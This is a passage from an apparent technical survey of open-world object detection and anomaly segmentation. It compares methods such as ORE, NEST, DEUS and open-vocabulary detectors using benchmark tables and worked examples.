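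ORE makes the final decision with an energy-based identifier. To build it, Joseph and colleagues use logits to compute the energy of each box in a small held-out set of known and unknown objects. They fit one Weibull distribution, a flexible curve with a single peak, to the energies of the known objects and another to those of the unknown objects. ORE labels a new box "unknown" if its energy is more likely under the distribution for unknown objects.

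In the first stage of their benchmark, the 20 VOC classes are known and the other 60 COCO classes are unknown. The table gives the number of boxes in which the detector assigns a known class to an unknown object, and the mean average precision (mAP) on known classes.

| Detector | Unknown objects given a known class | mAP, known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Faster R-CNN | 13,396 | 56.2% |
| ORE without the energy identifier | 12,064 | 56.4% |
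| ORE without the clustering loss | 9,011 | 56.0% |
| Full ORE | 8,234 | 56.3% |

The energy identifier accounts for about three quarters of the improvement, but it is the only part that needs labelled unknown objects, which conflicts with the stated goal of identifying unknown objects without explicit supervision. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* found that ORE also keeps training on the held-out set, so the labels affect the network's weights too. When the weights were frozen at that stage, mAP on known classes was 54.0% instead of 58.5%, and ORE labelled many known objects as unknown.

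Joseph and colleagues did not report ORE's unknown recall. Later papers report 4.9%, so ORE reduces wrong labels but finds only about one unknown object in 20. *Knowing the Unknown* also lists 10,459 wrong labels for ORE, well above the 8,234 in the original paper.

Learning new classes later, the open-world part of the task, works better. When an ordinary Faster R-CNN learned the next group of classes, its mAP on the first 20 classes fell from 56.2% to 4.1%. Fine-tuning on a stored set with at least 50 examples of each class raised it to 51.1%, and ORE reached 52.4% with the same fine-tuning.

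### Judging objects without their class

A detector can also estimate objectness in a way that depends less on the known classes. OrthogonalDet, a 2024 detector that Heo and colleagues use as their starting point, splits a box's feature vector $f$ into its length and its direction. The length determines the objectness $o$, and the direction determines the class logits, which include one for "unknown":

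$$p_i = \text{softmax}_i\!\left(g\!\left(\frac{f}{\lVert f\rVert}\right)\right)\cdot \text{sigmoid}\big(o(\lVert f\rVert)\big)$$

Multiplying the features by ten therefore can't make a class more probable relative to the others, although it does in an ordinary last layer. Suppose the softmax gives "unknown" 0.6 on a moose and 0.95 on empty road, and the objectness is 0.9 for the moose and 0.05 for the road. Multiplying the "unknown" probability by the objectness gives 0.54 for the moose and about 0.05 for the road, so the moose ranks well above it. OrthogonalDet finds 24.6% of the unknown objects on ORE's benchmark, although it still relies on pseudo-labels in training.

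*NEST* traces this benchmark's 15,704 labelled unknown objects through a related detector to examine where the remaining objects are missed. With outputs for known classes only, the detector placed a box on 67.3% of the unknown objects but assigned a known class to every one it boxed. It labelled trucks as cars in 66% of cases. Adding a "not known" output, which also covers background, corrected nearly all these labels, but the detector then found only 0.5% of the objects.

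The detector lost 61.1% of all unknown objects in its final step, which keeps only the 100 highest-ranked boxes per image. Background boxes displaced them because the detector assigned a patch of road a higher median probability of belonging to no known class (0.84) than it assigned an unknown object (0.69). Ranking the "not known" boxes in the opposite order raised unknown recall to 37.6%.

NEST replaces this ranking with a small network that predicts how well a box fits an object. Its target is the highest IoU between the box and any labelled object, and its loss is

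$$L_{\text{rank}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{P}} \left| s_i - \text{IoU}_i \right|$$

where $s_i$ is the predicted fit and $\mathcal{P}$ contains only boxes that overlap a labelled object by more than a set amount. A box on an unlabelled moose is usually not in $\mathcal{P}$, so training doesn't teach the ranker that the moose is background. With this ranking, the detector found 43.5% of the unknown objects, and its mAP on known classes was 62.4%, compared with 63.3% for the version without a "not known" output.

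NEST's results suggest that the recall ceiling can sometimes be raised without a better detector, since its base detector had already located two thirds of the unknown objects and then discarded them.

### The strongest recent systems

*Knowing the Unknown* describes objects by attributes such as "four legs" or "wheels". A language model lists attributes that several known classes share, and the detector learns to recognise these and others it discovers itself. An unknown object should show some of a known class's attributes but not all. The detector therefore multiplies the probability of a class by the geometric mean of that class's attribute scores. An exponent sets the strength of this correction.

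Suppose a moose gets a horse probability of 0.9 and attribute scores of 0.9 for "four legs", 0.9 for "hooves" and 0.1 for "mane". With an exponent of 1, the corrected horse probability is 0.39. A real horse with the same horse probability and 0.9 for all three attributes would get 0.81. In the experiments, adding the shared attributes raised unknown recall from 23.3% to 45.4%, and the correction reduced the number of unknown objects labeled as a known class from 6,264 to 3,648.

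DEUS, the system of Heo and colleagues, uses energy in a new way. It fixes 128 directions in feature space at equal angles to one another, assigns 64 to known objects and 64 to unknown ones, and computes an energy score for each half:

$$s_{\text{known}}(f) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{64} e^{\,w_i \cdot f}, \qquad s_{\text{unknown}}(f) = \log \sum_{i=65}^{128} e^{\,w_i \cdot f}$$

Training pushes the difference $s_{\text{unknown}} - s_{\text{known}}$ below a negative margin for labelled objects and above a positive one for pseudo-labelled unknown objects. Background should score low on both. In use, DEUS starts with the ordinary energy score over the known-class logits and adds the difference, rescaled to match:

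| Region | Energy over known classes | Rescaled difference | Logit for "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 4.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Moose | 2.5 | +2.0 | 4.5 |
| Empty road | −3.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |

In this invented example, the horse's logit for "horse" would be close to 4, so the detector labels it "horse". None of the moose's known-class logits can exceed 2.5, so the detector labels it "unknown". High energy favours "unknown" here, which reverses its meaning as an OOD score. Energy separates objects from empty road, and the difference between the two halves then separates unknown objects from known ones.

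The table shows unknown recall and mAP on known classes at the first stage of two benchmarks, M-OWODB and S-OWODB. M-OWODB is ORE's benchmark. S-OWODB uses only COCO and keeps related classes together, so no unknown class shares a broad category with a known one.

| System | M-OWODB: unknown recall | M-OWODB: mAP | S-OWODB: unknown recall | S-OWODB: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 4.9% | 56.0% | 1.5% | 61.4% |
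| OrthogonalDet | 24.6% | 61.3% | 24.6% | 71.6% |
| OrthogonalDet, corrected labels | 36.3% | 65.1% | – | – |
| *NEST* | 43.5% | 62.4% | 30.8% | 74.0% |
| *Knowing the Unknown* | 50.1% | 62.4% | 34.7% | 73.6% |
| DEUS | 65.1% | 66.2% | 68.7% | 71.6% |

DEUS has the highest unknown recall on both benchmarks, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Heo and colleagues reran OrthogonalDet on M-OWODB after correcting duplicated annotations, and the correction alone raised its unknown recall by almost 12 points. *NEST* and *Knowing the Unknown* also limit the number of boxes per image to 100, which isn't mentioned in the main DEUS comparison.

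Heo and colleagues' own test of their method's parts gives a better indication. With the same improved pseudo-labels, unknown recall was 36.8% without the two energy scores and 65.1% with them, while mAP stayed at 66%. On aerial photographs, DEUS had an unknown recall of 58.1%, compared with 23.7% for OrthogonalDet, but its recall fell to 28.1% at the next stage, after it had learned more classes.

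Unknown recall doesn't count false alarms. M-OWODB has about 1.5 labelled unknown objects per test image, so a detector that outputs 100 boxes per image can find most of them and still flag dozens of other regions. A robot that brakes for every unknown object would need a stricter threshold, and these figures don't show what the recall would be at that threshold.

The training photographs can also contain unlabeled objects from the test's unknown classes, which may make the task easier than it would be in use. *YOLOOC* (2024) criticizes this and proposes a benchmark in which new classes appear only at test time.

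### What counts as an object?

The moose is an obvious unknown object in the street photograph, but the cars' wheels, mirrors and windows are not on the class list either, and neither are the shadows. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani, 2022) argues that "detect every unknown object" is therefore an ill-posed task.

Image classifiers avoid this problem because they only have to score the image they are given. A detector must first find the regions that contain objects. The annotators' boxes provide examples of what counts as an object for known classes but not for anything else, and whether a wheel is an object or part of a car may depend on the application.

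Benchmarks define unknown objects using whatever labels they already have. On M-OWODB, the unknown objects are those in the 60 COCO classes outside VOC, so a recall of 65% means that the detector found 65% of those objects. COCO has no wheel class, so a detector isn't penalized for ignoring wheels, but any metric that includes precision counts each box around a wheel as a false alarm.

Hosoya and colleagues also criticise the two usual error measures, wilderness impact and absolute open-set error. Both count unknown objects that the detector gives a known label, but not known objects that it calls unknown. Both also depend on a single confidence threshold, and changing that threshold changed the ranking of methods. Hosoya and colleagues recommend average precision for unknown objects, which covers all thresholds but requires knowing exactly which objects should be found.

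Their solution is to restrict unknown objects to a super-class, a broad category that also contains the known classes. An app that recognises some animal species should flag an unfamiliar animal but ignore an unfamiliar chair. A driver-assistance system trained on one region's traffic signs should flag unfamiliar signs in another. This restriction defines which unknown objects the detector should find, so annotators can label all of them.

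Hosoya and colleagues tested the idea on animals and vehicles from OpenImages, on 200 bird species and on 400 kinds of traffic sign. For the birds, they treated 150 species as known and removed every training image of the other 50. They compared ORE, VOS and OpenDet, the detector from *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection*, with an ordinary detector that labels a box "unknown" when its class scores are uncertain. The specialised methods did no better than this baseline, or even worse, and none was good enough for practical use. Methods that score well on the usual error measures may therefore have little advantage in finding unknown objects.

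The restriction makes the task measurable by limiting it to unknown objects within the super-classes of the known classes. If the known classes are car, bus and horse, the super-classes are vehicles and animals, so a moose counts as an unknown object but a mattress on the road does not, even though detecting the mattress would matter to a driver.

Hosoya and colleagues also expect unknown objects to be easier to find when they resemble known ones. The benchmark results partly support this, since *NEST* and *Knowing the Unknown* have much lower unknown recall on S-OWODB, where known and unknown classes never share a super-class, than on M-OWODB, although DEUS does not. But even on M-OWODB, only 3% to 10% of unknown objects belong to a category for which the detector knows several classes, so resemblance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

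Other researchers keep the wider task and change the labels. *Beyond Known Objects* uses COCO-Open, a test set with exhaustive labels for both known and unknown objects. The paper's proposed detector finds 39.2% of the unknown objects in COCO-Open and 18.1% in LVIS, another densely labelled collection. Exhaustive labels let researchers count false alarms, but the annotators still had to decide where objects begin and end. The paper acknowledges that the definitions are sometimes inconsistent across categories.

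In *Towards Open World Detection*, Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan (2025) define an object as the smallest visible entity of at least minimal interest to an observer. This definition is flexible, but by using it they effectively concede Hosoya and colleagues' point, because a wheel may interest a mechanic but not a driver. Evaluators cannot count the objects a detector missed unless they specify the observer.

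NEST tries to assign each unknown object to a category after detecting it, rather than limiting unknown objects to a super-class in advance. The label "unknown animal" would be more useful to a self-driving car than "unknown", because an animal may move. NEST represents "animal" as a region in feature space around the known animals, widened to leave room for others. In a test with 60 known and 20 unknown COCO classes, it chose the right category for 49.5% of the unknown objects it found, or 26.7% of all unknown objects, including those it missed.

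### Detectors that take a list of words

An open-vocabulary detector has no fixed class list. It takes an image and a text prompt, and returns boxes, each with a confidence and a text label. ViLD, an early example described in *Identifying the Unknown* (2026), passes each class name through CLIP's text encoder and uses the resulting vector in place of the weights that a detector normally learns for the class. The logit for "moose" then depends on how well a region's features match the vector for that word.

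Adding a class therefore requires only a word instead of thousands of labelled boxes. This largely solves the problem of detecting objects that someone can name in advance. If a user asks for bottles, the detector can look for them even if nobody drew boxes around bottles in its training data.

An object that is missing from the prompt is still unknown. With the prompt "car, bus, horse", the detector compares the moose with these three words and may label it "horse" or draw no box. Any OOD score computed from the three logits has the same problem as before. Adding "moose" to the prompt helps only if someone thinks of it before the moose appears. A very long prompt covers more cases, but unusual debris or broken machinery may have no obvious name. *Identifying the Unknown* also describes a prompt-free mode, but this mode still picks names from a fixed reference vocabulary.

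Earlier exposure is a concern here, as it was with RUNA, and *Knowing the Unknown* argues that open-vocabulary detectors therefore shouldn't count as open-world detectors. The objection also applies, though less directly, to the paper's own method, because that method gets its attributes from a language model and encodes them with CLIP's text encoder.

Broad training doesn't guarantee that a detector will detect an object. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to paint unusual objects into street scenes, taking the objects' names from ChatGPT and WordNet. Several open-vocabulary detectors missed such objects, and whether they missed one depended more on its position in the image than on what it was. Generated objects may look slightly unnatural, but that alone would not explain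 why position matters so much. On real road anomalies, too, the best earlier open-vocabulary detector did worse than SynOE-OD.

The wording of the prompt may also matter. "Car" and "automobile" mean the same thing, but their text vectors differ, so a fixed confidence threshold can accept a box with one word and reject it with the other. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) proposes a benchmark for this effect. The benchmark uses 1,000 images each from COCO and LVIS and keeps equivalent phrases separate from broader ones, because a detector should return more boxes for "vehicle" than for "car". Two people checked whether the phrases were equivalent and sounded natural.

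### Scoring pixels instead of boxes

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. It outputs $K$ logits for each one, so the scores for classifiers carry over with a pixel $u$ in place of a box. MaxLogit, for example, becomes

$$S(x,u) = \max_i f_i(x,u)$$

Researchers call this use anomaly segmentation, and *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes it as a form of OOD detection. It uses no proposals or detection threshold, so every pixel of the moose gets a score. This removes the recall ceiling on box-based scores, although the network can still assign those pixels to a known class with high confidence.

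Segmentation also avoids much of the argument about what counts as an object, because annotators label nearly every pixel. A wheel is part of "car", and a shadow on the road is part of "road". A region is anomalous if none of the labels fits, whether or not it is a separate object.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this in the paper that proposed MaxLogit, using two test sets they built. StreetHazards contains computer-generated street scenes with unusual objects added. BDD-Anomaly contains real driving scenes from BDD100K, with classes such as motorcycles and trains kept out of training. As in their multi-label experiment, FPR95 measures how many ordinary items are wrongly flagged, but here the items are pixels.

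| Test set | MSP: FPR95 / AUROC | MaxLogit: FPR95 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards | 33.7% / 87.7% | 26.5% / 89.3% |
| BDD-Anomaly | 24.5% / 87.7% | 14.0% / 92.6% |

MaxLogit is better than MSP on both, even though a pixel normally has only one correct class. One likely reason is that MSP drops along the outlines of ordinary objects, where a pixel could belong to either of two neighbouring classes.

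Even with error rates lower than those for boxes, most flagged pixels can be false alarms because anomalous pixels are rare. Suppose a moose covers 1% of a photograph with a million pixels. At the error rate for BDD-Anomaly, MaxLogit would correctly flag 9,500 pixels and wrongly flag about 138,600, so only 6% of the flagged pixels would belong to the moose.

Most methods apply one threshold to the whole image, which is part of the difficulty. *OoDDINO* (2025) first runs a detector that looks for anomalous regions, then sets separate thresholds for the foreground and the background. It reports better results than earlier methods on two benchmarks. This approach brings back boxes as a guide, but pixels outside them still have scores and can be flagged.

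Newer work mostly uses other test sets. For example, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports results on RoadAnomaly, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, the last of which has a separate part for obstacles on the road. Limiting the search to the road is another practical answer to the definition problem, because anything solid in a car's path matters, whatever its class.

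A map of anomalous pixels doesn't show how many objects there are. A flock of sheep can appear as a single patch, and a small crate may contribute too few pixels to affect the average. Some benchmarks therefore require methods to find each anomalous object separately. One of these is OoDIS, on which Ilyas and colleagues tested SynOE-OD.
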